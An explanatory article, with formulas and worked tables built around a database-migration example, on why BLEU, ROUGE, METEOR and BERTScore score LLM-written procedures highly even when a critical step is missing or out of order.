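# Why text-similarity metrics give high scores to LLM outputs with missing or misordered steps

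## What do similarity metrics compare, and what makes a set of steps work?

A text-similarity metric is a formula that scores a text (the candidate) by how closely it matches another text that someone has already approved (the reference). Researchers built the first such metrics for machine translation and summarization, where a person would otherwise have to read every output. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also write recipes, repair instructions, plans for software agents, and workflows, which are sets of tasks that a computer carries out in a fixed order. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice.

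Researchers can't carry out every procedure a model writes, such as replacing a kitchen faucet, so many studies compare the model's steps with a reference instead. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two similarity metrics, ROUGE and BERTScore, remain common points of comparison for generated plans. Companies also need to compare procedures. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows for handling outages. A new language model or a changed prompt often produces a different workflow from the same guide, and an engineer then has to decide whether it still does what the approved one did. Suppose its similarity score drops from 0.90 to 0.84. The engineer can't tell from the score alone whether the wording changed harmlessly or the workflow lost something essential.

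### Steps and the order between them

Take a small job for a system administrator. The goal is to update a database while keeping a way to restore the old data. The reference has five steps and 25 words:

*stop the web server / back up the database / run the migration script on the database / check that the new tables exist / start the web server*

A migration script is a program that changes how a database stores its contents. The slashes are only for the reader, and the metric receives the words without them.

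Chang and colleagues define a procedure as a "goal-conditioned sequence of actions". But a sequence often specifies more order than the task requires, because some steps could be swapped. People who study workflows therefore tend to use a directed acyclic graph $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is a set of points representing steps, $E$ is a set of arrows between them, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. In *PowerDAG* (2026), a paper on an AI system for analyzing electricity grids, an arrow from one step to another means the first must finish before the second begins, and two steps with no path of arrows between them can go in either order. Because the graph has no loops, at least one order satisfies all the arrows, and often several do. A repeated step appears as two separate points, so repetition creates no loop.

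Each arrow is a dependency, meaning that one step must come before another. A careful administrator would draw four arrows here, linking the five steps in a single chain. The effects of ignoring a dependency vary widely. If the administrator looks for the new tables before running the script, the check fails immediately. Running the script before the backup produces no error, but the old data is lost.

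*Automated planning*, the branch of AI in which a program searches for actions that reach a goal, has a strict notion of order that covers only part of this. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) defines a necessary order between two facts as one where the first must be true before the second can be, whatever actions are taken. The new tables have to exist before the script can run, so that order is necessary. Making the backup first isn't necessary in this sense, because the script will run without it, although skipping it undermines the goal. The paper shows that deciding whether even a necessary order holds is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. That result assumes a full formal description of the task, which a recipe or a repair guide never has.

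### When a step is critical

A critical step is one the procedure needs to reach its stated goal. Planning theory has a close counterpart, the "action landmark", which *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines as an action that every valid plan from a given starting state to a given goal must include.

Whether a step is critical depends on the starting state and the goal. The backup step isn't needed if a fresh copy of the database already exists, so we assume from here on that there is no such copy. Restarting the web server isn't critical for the goal as stated, but it would be if the goal also required a working website. Checking the new tables changes nothing in the database, so skipping the check only leaves the administrator less sure that the migration worked. Stopping the server first is critical only if someone might write to the database in the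 meantime. Only the backup and the migration are critical either way.

In real outputs too, whether a plan works depends on the goal and circumstances. Rahmani and colleagues describe a model that was asked how to make cake flour from all-purpose flour. The reference plan replaces two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch and then sifts. The model's plan measures the flour, sifts it several times and stores it in an airtight container, but never adds cornstarch, so the result is still all-purpose flour. Chang and colleagues describe a plan for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment that skips the 30 days the co-owners have to make an offer. Some omissions are harmless, though. Under the grading instructions that Rahmani and colleagues used, a plan for posting a package can leave out removing old labels, because it's reasonable to assume a new box.

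How many of a reference's steps are critical depends on who prepared it. In *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024) count a task as complete only once an agent has executed every step in the graph in line with its dependencies, so every step is critical by definition. Articles from the how-to site wikiHow also contain encouragement, asides and optional variations, so Rahmani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 delete every step the task didn't strictly require and put the rest in a workable order. Three people checked 200 of the results, and a majority accepted 81.5% of them.

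Whether a failure is "critical" is a judgment, and people don't always agree on it. In early trials by Chang and colleagues, many annotators either treated any difference from the reference as critical or overlooked plain failures because the text read smoothly. Their agreement was only 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Better training materials and a qualification test raised it to 0.593 for the simple question of whether a procedure contains any critical failure. That is usable, but far less consistent than a measurement would be. The database example mostly avoids this problem, because anyone can try to restore the old data and see what comes back.

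### Three candidates

Suppose that three models each write a version of the procedure.

| Candidate | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|
| MISSING | stop the web server / run the migration script on the database / check that the new tables exist / start the web server | 21 |
| SWAPPED | stop the web server / run the migration script on the database / back up the database / check that the new tables exist / start the web server | 25 |
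| REWORDED | shut down the web server / take a backup of the database / apply the migration script to the database / confirm that the new tables are there / bring the web server back up | 31 |

MISSING omits the backup. Once the script has changed the database, no copy of its earlier state exists, and no later step can create one. SWAPPED includes a backup and contains exactly the same words as the reference, but the administrator makes the copy after the change, so restoring it would return the new data. Someone who followed either version would probably notice nothing wrong until somebody needed the old data, since the new tables exist and the website comes back.

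REWORDED is a paraphrase that keeps every step and its meaning, and it works. Any score meant to show whether the procedure works should rank REWORDED above the other two.

### Metrics that count shared words

The oldest metrics are lexical, meaning they score a candidate by the words or runs of words it shares with the reference. A run of $n$ consecutive words is an n-gram. The step "back up the database" contains four 1-grams (its single words) and three 2-grams ("back up", "up the" and "the database").

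Let $m_n$ be the number of n-grams that match between the two texts, $c_n$ the number in the candidate and $r_n$ the number in the reference. Then precision and recall are

$$P_n = \frac{m_n}{c_n}, \qquad R_n = \frac{m_n}{r_n}.$$

Precision is the share of the candidate that also occurs in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that also occurs in the candidate. Suppose the reference is "back up the database" and the candidate is the version in REWORDED, "take a backup of the database", which means the same thing. The two share only "the" and "database", since "backup" as one word matches neither "back" nor "up". Single-word precision is therefore 2/6 and recall is 2/4. For 2-grams the only match is "the database", which gives 1/5 and 1/3. Extra words in the candidate lower precision and omitted words lower recall, so one would look at recall to detect a missing step.

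BLEU, the best-known lexical metric, doesn't use recall. Its designers at IBM wanted a cheap, repeatable test for machine translation, and Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain the choice. A translation test often has several references, each with its own wording, and a translation that reproduced all of those wordings at once would be a bad one. They used precision for n-grams of one to four words, and added a penalty for short candidates that they describe as "a recall on length". With $c$ for the length of the candidate in words and $r$ for that of the reference,

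$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \left(P_1 P_2 P_3 P_4\right)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r. \end{cases}$$

The bracket is a geometric mean, and $BP$ is the brevity penalty. An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so a candidate can't raise its score by repeating it. The brevity penalty depends only on length, so a candidate that omits a step and adds as many words elsewhere may lose precision because of the additions but isn't penalized for being short.

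Because the score uses a geometric mean, it is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. That seldom matters in the original use, where the counts add up over an entire test set. For single short texts, researchers often use smoothed variants that avoid the zero.

The evidence for BLEU also comes from whole test sets. Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of English-speaking judges on Chinese-to-English translation, but they compared just three translation systems and two human translators. This supports using BLEU to rank translators by their average work. It is much weaker evidence that the score of a single text is reliable, and it doesn't cover instructions that somebody has to follow.

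ROUGE is a family of metrics for summaries. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), wanted to replace some of the thousands of hours that people spent grading summaries by hand, and chose recall, since a summary should cover what the reference covers. ROUGE-1 is the single-word recall $R_1$. It ignores order completely. Current software usually reports precision as well, along with F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

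$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

ROUGE-L brings order in through the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ of $r$ words and a candidate $Y$ of $c$ words,

$$R_{LCS} = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{r}, \qquad P_{LCS} = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{c},$$

and F1 combines them as before. (Lin's formula has a setting that shifts the weight between the two, and in the summarization contests of the time only recall counted.) Lin's own illustration takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one 2-gram with it, so a 2-gram metric rates them equally. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the faithful one and 0.5 to the one that reverses who killed whom.

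Lin points out a weakness in ROUGE-L. "The gunman police killed" also gets 0.5, because the metric counts either "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both. A second version of ROUGE-L, for summaries of several sentences, compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence, regardless of position, and pools the matches. If each step is its own sentence, the order of the steps doesn't affect the score.

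### Metrics that compare embeddings

Lexical metrics treat "stop" and "shut down" as unrelated. Embedding metrics try to fix this. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a word or a text, so that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

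The result is 1 when the two lists, drawn as arrows, point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

One option is to turn each whole text into a single embedding and take the cosine of the pair. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, trained a model for this purpose. They tested it on pairs of sentences that people had rated from 0 to 5 for how closely related they were, and checked whether the cosines ranked the pairs in the same order as the ratings. Training raised the correlation well above the 54.81 out of 100 they got by averaging the word embeddings of BERT, the underlying language model. But texts can be closely related in meaning without being equivalent. Two sets of instructions for updating the same database are closely related even if one of them doesn't work.

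BERTScore goes word by word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it for machine translation and image captions, and their opening complaint was about paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Their method starts by splitting both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model then gives each token an embedding that also reflects the words around it, so "back" in "back up the database" differs from "back" in "back door". Each token in one text pairs with whichever token in the other has the highest cosine similarity to it. Averaging those best matches over the reference gives recall, and averaging them over the candidate gives precision:

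$$R_{BERT} = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{x_i \in x} \max_{y_j \in y} \cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_j), \qquad P_{BERT} = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{y_j \in y} \max_{x_i \in x} \cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{y}_j).$$

Here $x$ is the reference, $y$ is the candidate, and the vertical bars give the number of tokens. F1 again combines the two.

The matching is greedy, so several tokens can match the same partner. One "database" in the candidate can match every "database" in the reference. The formula has no term for position, so order can affect the score only through the embeddings, each of which depends partly on the surrounding text. Zhang and colleagues considered this a strength. They noted that BLEU barely penalizes a swap from "A because B" to "B because A" when A and B are long, and argued that contextual embeddings capture such distant relations better.

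Researchers using BERTScore can weight tokens by inverse document frequency, which makes words that are rare in the reference texts count for more. They can also rescale the score. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues computed the average score $b$ for a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences and replaced each score $R$ with $(R - b)/(1 - b)$. Unrelated sentences then score near 0. Rescaling doesn't change rankings, but a raw 0.9 and a rescaled 0.9 are very different results, so it helps to check which one a study reports.

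### An average against a set of requirements

All of these metrics assume that the more similar a text is to the reference, the better it is. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly and adds that most metrics were developed for one particular task, such as translation or summarization, which raises doubts about using them for another. The assumption is reasonable for summaries. A summary with four of the five main points is mostly good, and the human grades that Lin used to test ROUGE were themselves percentages of content covered.

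A procedure doesn't earn partial credit in that way. Write $K$ for its critical steps and $D$ for the dependencies that the goal requires. Then

$$\text{success} = \prod_{s \in K} \text{present}(s) \; \times \prod_{(a,b) \in D} \text{in order}(a,b),$$

where every factor is either 1 or 0. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, however many of the other factors are 1. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore add up credit over words and divide by the number of words. BLEU multiplies its four precisions, but the lost step in MISSING brings none of them to zero. Every remaining word still occurs in the reference, so single-word precision stays perfect. Only the longer n-grams that run across the gap fail to match, and the brevity penalty lowers the score further because the text is shorter. The cosine of two text embeddings involves no explicit count, but it too squeezes the whole text into one comparison.

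A metric that averages over words weights each step by its length. The reference uses four words for backing up the database, four for starting the web server and six for checking the new tables. The backup therefore counts as much as starting the server and less than checking the tables, even though only the backup makes it possible to restore the old data. Weighting words by rarity doesn't fix this, because a word's rarity has little to do with what happens if someone skips the step.

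Chang and colleagues, and later Rahmani and colleagues, apply the all-or-nothing rule to each procedure. An LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs against instructions or a reference, looks for critical failures, and a single one makes the procedure invalid. They average only across procedures. Chang and colleagues also used the rule to track models during training. Surface errors, such as repeated steps or the wrong number of steps, fell early and then leveled off. The share of valid procedures kept rising after that, so a model can learn what a set of instructions looks like well before it can reliably write one that works.

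## Why does leaving out one step cost so little in word overlap?

Suppose a model copies a 500-word reference exactly but leaves out one ten-word step. The other 490 words all match. A metric that counts shared words lowers the score only for the ten missing words, which make up 2% of the reference.

### The cost of a cut

Let $f$ be the share of the reference's words that the candidate leaves out, and suppose it copies everything else exactly. Every word in the candidate still occurs in the reference, so single-word precision stays at 1, while recall falls to $1-f$. The candidate's length is $c = (1-f)\,r$. Putting these into the formulas for F1 and for BLEU's brevity penalty gives

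$$P_1 = 1, \qquad R_1 = 1-f, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2(1-f)}{2-f}, \qquad BP = e^{\,1 - 1/(1-f)}.$$

| Share of words left out | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | Brevity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (10 words of 500) | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.895 |
| one sixth | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.819 |
| 30% | 0.700 | 0.824 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.368 |

When a small part of the text is left out, F1 falls only about half as much as recall, because it averages recall with a precision that is still perfect. This matters in practice because ROUGE is widely used. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) found it in 79% of the recent summarization papers they surveyed, and they report their own ROUGE scores as F1.

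The table also shows that one step isn't always a small share of a procedure. The median workflow in the tests by Kanda and colleagues has six steps. If the steps are equally long, losing one gives a brevity penalty of 0.819, close to the average BLEU of 0.79 that they measured at their mildest level of deletion. So a missing step barely lowers the score in long procedures. In short ones the drop is noticeable, and BLEU falls much faster than ROUGE as more text is deleted.

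BLEU also loses matches on the n-grams that span the join where a middle step was removed. There are six of these however long the missing step was: one 2-gram, two 3-grams and three 4-grams. In the 500-word example, they reduce the geometric mean of the four precisions to 0.997, and the BLEU score is 0.977.

If the missing step is the first or the last, removing it creates no new join between steps, so all four precisions stay perfect. A score based on precision alone would then be 1 for a procedure without its final step, because precision counts only the words and phrases that the candidate contains. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues illustrate this problem in *BLEU* (2002), the paper that introduced the metric, with a "translation" that consists of the two words "of the". Against three references of 16 to 18 words, its single-word precision is 2/2 and its 2-gram precision is 1/1.

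Papineni and colleagues added a brevity penalty to BLEU to lower the scores of outputs that are too short. They compute it from the total length of all the outputs in a test set, because computing it for each sentence would penalize short sentences heavily for small differences in length. A procedure that lacks a step can therefore go unpenalized if another in the set is a few words longer than its reference.

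### The broken copy beats the working paraphrase

The database example from the previous section shows what this does to a comparison. MISSING copies the reference but omits the backup. REWORDED keeps all five steps in different words. These are their scores, with each text treated as one continuous sequence:

| | MISSING | REWORDED |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word precision | 21/21 | 19/31 |
| Single-word recall | 21/25 | 19/25 |
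| 2-gram precision | 19/20 | 13/30 |
| 3-gram precision | 17/19 | 7/29 |
| 4-gram precision | 15/18 | 3/28 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.827 | 1 |
| **ROUGE-1 F1** | 0.913 | 0.679 |
| **ROUGE-L F1** | 0.913 | 0.607 |
| **BLEU** | 0.758 | 0.288 |

The procedure that loses the old data scores much higher on all three metrics. The only n-grams in MISSING that don't match the reference are the six that span the join ("server run", "web server run" and so on), and most of its BLEU loss comes from the brevity penalty. Adding the useless step "then wait five minutes" to the end would bring MISSING to 25 words, remove the penalty and raise BLEU slightly, to 0.761.

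A coincidence raises REWORDED's BLEU score. Its last step is "bring the web server back up", and in the reference, "stop the web server" is followed directly by "back up the database". The words "the web server back up" therefore match across the boundary between two steps, although they mean something else there. This coincidence produces two of REWORDED's three matching 4-grams. If the last step were "bring the web server online", REWORDED's BLEU would be 0.194.

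*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives an example of the same pattern outside procedures. For a question about the Apollo 11 mission, a factually wrong answer that shares most of its n-grams with the approved one gets a "deceptively high" ROUGE score, while a correct answer that uses synonyms scores lower.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examines a larger example, a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had edited that entry, while the others were fully automatic and mostly tuned to score well on BLEU. Without this one unusual entry, BLEU agreed well with the judges. But the entry was unusual in the same way as REWORDED, since it was better and worded less predictably.

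### Every word counts the same

MISSING lacks one particular step. Leaving out each of the others in turn shows how little the scores have to do with the consequences.

| Step left out | Words | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop the web server | 4 | 0.913 | 0.827 | works if nobody writes to the database meanwhile |
| back up the database | 4 | 0.913 | 0.758 | nobody can restore the old data |
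| run the migration script on the database | 7 | 0.837 | 0.666 | the database never changes |
| check that the new tables exist | 6 | 0.864 | 0.661 | works, but nobody has confirmed it |
| start the web server | 4 | 0.913 | 0.827 | works, but the website stays down |

The drop in ROUGE-1 depends on how many words are missing, so skipping the check lowers the score more than skipping the backup. Omitting a short warning from a real manual ("unplug it first") would lower it less than either, and omitting a long paragraph of optional tips would lower it the most.

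BLEU scores the version that never runs the migration slightly higher than the version that only skips the check, because the backup and migration steps both end in "the database". After the migration step is cut, "the database" is still followed by "check that", as in the reference, so five of the six n-grams across the cut still match. Whether the n-grams across a cut match depends on such coincidences of wording.

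Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that BLEU weights all words equally when it scores a translation, so leaving out a word that carries content lowers the score no more than leaving out a word like "of". They compare two real translations of a sentence about an Iranian official, Kharazi, who was going to boycott a conference. The first left out the boycott and matched 27 single words, 20 2-grams, 15 3-grams and ten 4-grams. The second kept the boycott as "will not attend" and matched 24, 19, 15 and 12. The counts are close, but two judges gave the first translation 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it preserved, and the second 5 and 4.

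### Giving recall more weight

An obvious remedy for omissions is to let recall count for more. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, built a translation metric on this idea. They argue that the brevity penalty doesn't make up for the absence of recall, and they combine single-word precision and recall in a mean that leans heavily toward recall:

$$F_{mean} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}.$$

Across seven Chinese-to-English translation systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.817, compared with 0.941 for recall alone and 0.964 for the full METEOR metric. Seven systems is a small sample, but the gap between BLEU and recall is large and suggests that people mind when a translation leaves things out.

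MISSING has a METEOR $F_{mean}$ of 0.854, lower than its F1 of 0.913, so the omission shows up more clearly. REWORDED gets 0.742 if only identical words match, but METEOR can also match synonyms and words with the same stem. If four of REWORDED's verbs matched their counterparts ("apply" for "run", say), its $F_{mean}$ would be 0.898, above MISSING's. METEOR then deducts up to half the score when the matches are scattered in short pieces. The matching words in MISSING form just two unbroken pieces, so the deduction is only about 0.04%.

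This fixes a defect, and it targets omissions more directly than the other remedies for lexical metrics. But a recall-weighted mean is still based on word counts. Leaving out the check instead of the backup gives an $F_{mean}$ of 0.779, so the harmless omission still lowers the score more.

We could also remove everything optional from the reference. *A Practical Guide* notes that ROUGE is useful when the approved answer contains key terms that a good response must include. If we reduce the database reference to its two critical steps, the backup and the migration, single-word recall is 0.727 for MISSING and 0.818 for REWORDED. This ranks the two answers correctly, but only because "back up" in REWORDED's last step happens to match words in the reference. If that step said "bring the web server online", REWORDED would score 0.636, below MISSING again. This approach also relies on a person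 to identify the critical steps when trimming the reference.

### Adding more references

Another remedy, aimed at paraphrases, is to collect several good versions of the same procedure so that a candidate can match whichever is closest. Lin's ROUGE scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the best result. If REWORDED were one of the references, a model that wrote the same words would get a perfect score.

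Adding references raises scores. Papineni and colleagues report that the same human translator's work scored 0.2571 on BLEU against two references and 0.3468 against four. More references also make comparisons between models steadier. Casola and colleagues repeatedly drew different sets of human-written summaries as references and checked whether the ranking of summarization systems changed. With a single reference, BLEU and ROUGE rankings often changed between draws. On one set of news articles, the version of ROUGE that uses the best-matching reference needed five to ten references to become about as stable as BERTScore was with one.

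None of this helps with omissions, and it can hide them. Under the best-match rule an extra reference can raise a candidate's score but never lower it. BLEU has a further problem, because its brevity penalty uses the reference whose length is closest to the candidate's. Suppose the evaluator adds a terse but complete version of the database procedure:

*stop web server / back up database / run migration script on database / check new tables exist / start web server*

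This reference has 18 words. MISSING has 21, which is closer to 18 than to 25, so BLEU's brevity penalty no longer applies. Its score rises from 0.758 to 0.917, even though both references include the backup and MISSING still omits it.

### Weighting rare words

The third remedy is to stop treating all words alike. Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, objected that BLEU has no model of which words matter, and they borrowed one from search engines. The tf.idf weight of a word in a document is

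$$w = (1 + \log tf)\,\log\frac{N}{df},$$

where $tf$ is the number of times the word occurs in that document, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $df$ is the number of documents that contain the word. A word that is frequent in one text and rare elsewhere gets a high weight.

In one example, two systems translated a French sentence about company heads under investigation. Both matched the same number of words in the human translation, so each had a single-word recall of 0.654. But the first matched "heads" and "confrontation" where the second matched "case" and "had". With the weights, recall was 0.533 for the first and 0.421 for the second, which fits the impression that the first preserved more of the content. Across 100 news texts, weighting raised the correlation between recall and human ratings of preserved meaning from 0.67–0.70 to 0.84–0.87, depending on which human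 translation served as the reference. Those correlations are based on only four translation systems and aren't statistically significant.

The weights reduce the influence of words like "the", which improves the scoring of translations. For procedures they can be counterproductive, because the more documents include a precaution, the less weight its words get. If every text in a collection of database procedures tells the administrator to back up first, the words "back" and "up" occur in all $N$ documents. Their weight is then $\log(N/df) = \log 1 = 0$, so omitting them does not lower weighted single-word recall.

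Vocabulary carries some information about importance if somebody supplies examples of what is important. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' summaries to label which sentences in hospital notes had been worth including, then tested ways of predicting those labels. It scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen important sentence above a randomly chosen unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5. Sentence length scored 0.593, and a simple statistical model trained on tf.idf values scored 0.767.

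Hospital notes aren't procedures, and the LLM that assigned the labels agreed only moderately with clinicians. Still, length barely predicted importance, which is a problem for any metric that in effect weights steps by length. Learning which words go with important content worked better, and word rarity alone doesn't provide that information. The detector built on this work first judges whether a sentence matters, then whether the summary covers it. A lexical metric judges only coverage, and only roughly.

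### When the model uses its own words

The formulas at the start of this section assume that the candidate copies everything except the missing step. A little rewording can lower the scores more than the omission does. If the candidate keeps every step of the 500-word procedure but replaces five scattered words with synonyms, it gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.990 and a BLEU of 0.975, almost exactly the scores it got for dropping the ten-word step. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether a step is missing or five words were harmlessly changed.

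When wording can vary more, the whole range of scores drops. Casola and colleagues scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same texts. The average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100 on three datasets, even though researchers use these summaries as the standard of quality. At that level, good work is much more likely to get a low score than broken work is to get a high one.

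A missing step may not lower the score. Deleting the backup step from REWORDED raises its ROUGE-1 F1 from 0.679 to 0.680 and its BLEU from 0.288 to 0.345, while its ROUGE-L falls from 0.607 to 0.600. Only two of the six words in the deleted step, "take a backup of the database", matched the reference, so the step was lowering precision almost as much as it was raising recall.

There is a simple condition for when this happens. Let $m$ be the number of matching words, so that $F_1 = 2m/(c+r)$. Removing a step with $k$ words, $j$ of which match, raises F1 whenever

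$$\frac{j}{k} < \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

Every word in a copied step matches, so $j/k$ is 1 and removing the step always lowers F1. In REWORDED, $j/k$ is 0.333, just below half of F1 (0.339), so removing the step raises the score.

Oliva and colleagues consider lexical metrics most useful where the output has to match the reference closely, but a broken procedure can also get a high score under those conditions. An experiment that deletes steps from a reference produces near-copies of it. Real outputs, such as the regenerated workflows that engineers at Microsoft have to check, vary more, so an output with a missing step may also be heavily reworded.

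## Why do embedding metrics often notice a missing step even less?

A lexical metric gives no credit for a word missing from the candidate. MISSING lacks the four words "back up the database", so its ROUGE-1 recall drops by 4/25, to 0.84. BERTScore still gives those four words most of their credit, because it pairs every reference word with the most similar word in the candidate, wherever that word occurs.

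### Missing words still find partners

"The" occurs five times in MISSING, so it is easy to match. "Database" occurs only once, in the migration step. That occurrence already matches the reference's other "database", but greedy matching can use it twice. "Back" and "up" no longer occur in MISSING, so greedy matching pairs each with the closest token, perhaps "start" or "run". These similarities are all below 1, since even "database" has a slightly different embedding in a backup step than in a migration step, but none is likely to be near 0.

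A rough formula for the loss follows from this. Let $f$ be the share of the reference's tokens that belong to the missing step, and suppose the candidate copies everything else. The copied tokens match with a similarity of about 1. Let $s$ be the average similarity between the missing step's tokens and their substitute partners. Then

$$R_{BERT} \approx (1-f)\cdot 1 + f s = 1 - f(1-s), \qquad P_{BERT} \approx 1, \qquad F_1 \approx \frac{2R_{BERT}}{1 + R_{BERT}}.$$

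For MISSING, $f$ is 0.16 if we count words. With an illustrative $s$ of 0.85, BERTScore recall is 0.976 and F1 is 0.988, compared with 0.840 and 0.913 for ROUGE-1. The missing step lowers ROUGE-1 recall by $f$ but BERTScore recall by only $f(1-s)$, so in this example the substitutes make the drop 85% smaller.

The formula is approximate because removing a step also changes the context of the words around it. This shifts their embeddings a little, so the copied words match slightly less than perfectly.

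Omitting a step lowers the score least when the remaining steps share its vocabulary. Steps in a procedure tend to share vocabulary because they keep referring to the same few objects. For example, "Back up the database" appears next to another step about the same database. If a washing-machine repair guide mentions electricity only in "unplug the machine", omitting that step would lower the score somewhat more per word.

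Some other metrics restrict the reuse of partners. Zhang and colleagues mention Word Mover's Distance, which looks for the best overall matching between two texts instead of matching each word independently. Under that rule, the two "database" tokens in the reference could not both be matched to the one in MISSING. One of them would still get a partner, but a less similar one.

### How much of this is the scale?

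The drop is small partly because of the scale on which researchers report BERTScore. According to Zhang, Kishore and Wu's note *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, scores computed with the large version of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, so a drop of 0.012 is more than a tenth of the usual range.

Rescaling spreads these scores out by moving the baseline $b$, the average for random sentence pairs, to 0. The documentation for the BERTScore software, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, gives an example in which an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759. That implies a baseline of about 0.831 for the default English model, which is RoBERTa-large. After rescaling, the loss in recall is

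$$f \cdot \frac{1-s}{1-b}.$$

The table applies this to MISSING for three values of $s$.

| Average substitute match $s$ | Raw recall | Raw F1 | Rescaled recall | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.858 | 0.928 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| 0.95 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| *ROUGE-1, for comparison* | 0.840 | 0.913 | – | – |

If $s$ equals $b$, the fraction is 1 and the rescaled loss is $f$, the same as the loss in ROUGE-1 recall. In that case the words of the missing step match the remaining text no better than they would match a random sentence, and BERTScore is as sensitive as ROUGE. The row for 0.85 is close to this. But the rest of a procedure about the same server and database should contain closer matches than a random sentence does. To that extent BERTScore is less sensitive than ROUGE, and rescaling can't correct this.

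Rescaling also doesn't change rankings. On one set of German-to-English machine translations, the average score fell from 0.9311 to 0.5758 after rescaling, while the correlation with human ratings stayed the same. By the estimate above, a copied procedure with one step missing scores far higher than the average translation on either scale.

### A policy brief cut down to its title

The estimate assumes that the candidate copies the reference. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested a candidate written in a model's own words. In their benchmark, language models turn a scientific paper into a policy brief, a short text for officials that sets out the problem, findings, methods and policy implications. They took a brief about how central banks handle climate risks, written by a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. They deleted its sections one by one from the end and compared each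 version with the brief that the source paper's authors had published.

| What remains | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full brief | 0.8689 | 0.8599 | 0.8644 |
| 75% (no policy implications) | 0.8721 | 0.8612 | 0.8666 |
| 50% (no methods either) | 0.8829 | 0.8551 | 0.8688 |
| 25% (title and policy problem) | 0.8828 | 0.8174 | 0.8489 |
| Title only | 0.8738 | 0.7839 | 0.8264 |

Deleting half the brief raised its F1. The first section deleted was the policy implications, the part an official would act on, and that deletion also raised the score.

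Most of this comes from precision, which averages over the words in the candidate and so rises when someone deletes words that matched worse than the rest. If the two halves of the brief were equally long, the deleted half had an average match of about 0.855 and the remaining half about 0.883. The deletion raised precision by 0.0140 and lowered recall by only 0.0048, so their harmonic mean, F1, went up. The same thing happened on a small scale in the database example, where deleting the backup from REWORDED raised its ROUGE-1 F1.

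Recall fell so little because the reference's words didn't match the deleted half perfectly in the first place. Let $q$ be the average similarity between the words that lost their partners and those old partners. The loss in recall is then about $f(q-s)$ instead of $f(1-s)$. If half of the reference's words lost their partners, a drop of 0.0048 means that their average similarity to the new partners was only about 0.01 lower than to the old ones.

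The slight rise in recall at the first cut is odder, because deleting words from the candidate only removes possible matches for the reference words. With fixed embeddings, recall could never rise. The embeddings of the remaining words must have changed when the text around them did. This is a plausible explanation for a change of 0.0013, and it suggests that a difference in the third decimal place means little.

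Wu and colleagues conclude that BERTScore "remains high even when key sections are missing", but whether the scores are high depends partly on the scale. If these are raw scores from the default English model, rescaling turns the five F1 values into roughly 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.10 and −0.03. Those are low, and the title alone scores slightly worse than a random pair of sentences. Rescaling doesn't change the order, so the half brief still scores higher than the full one.

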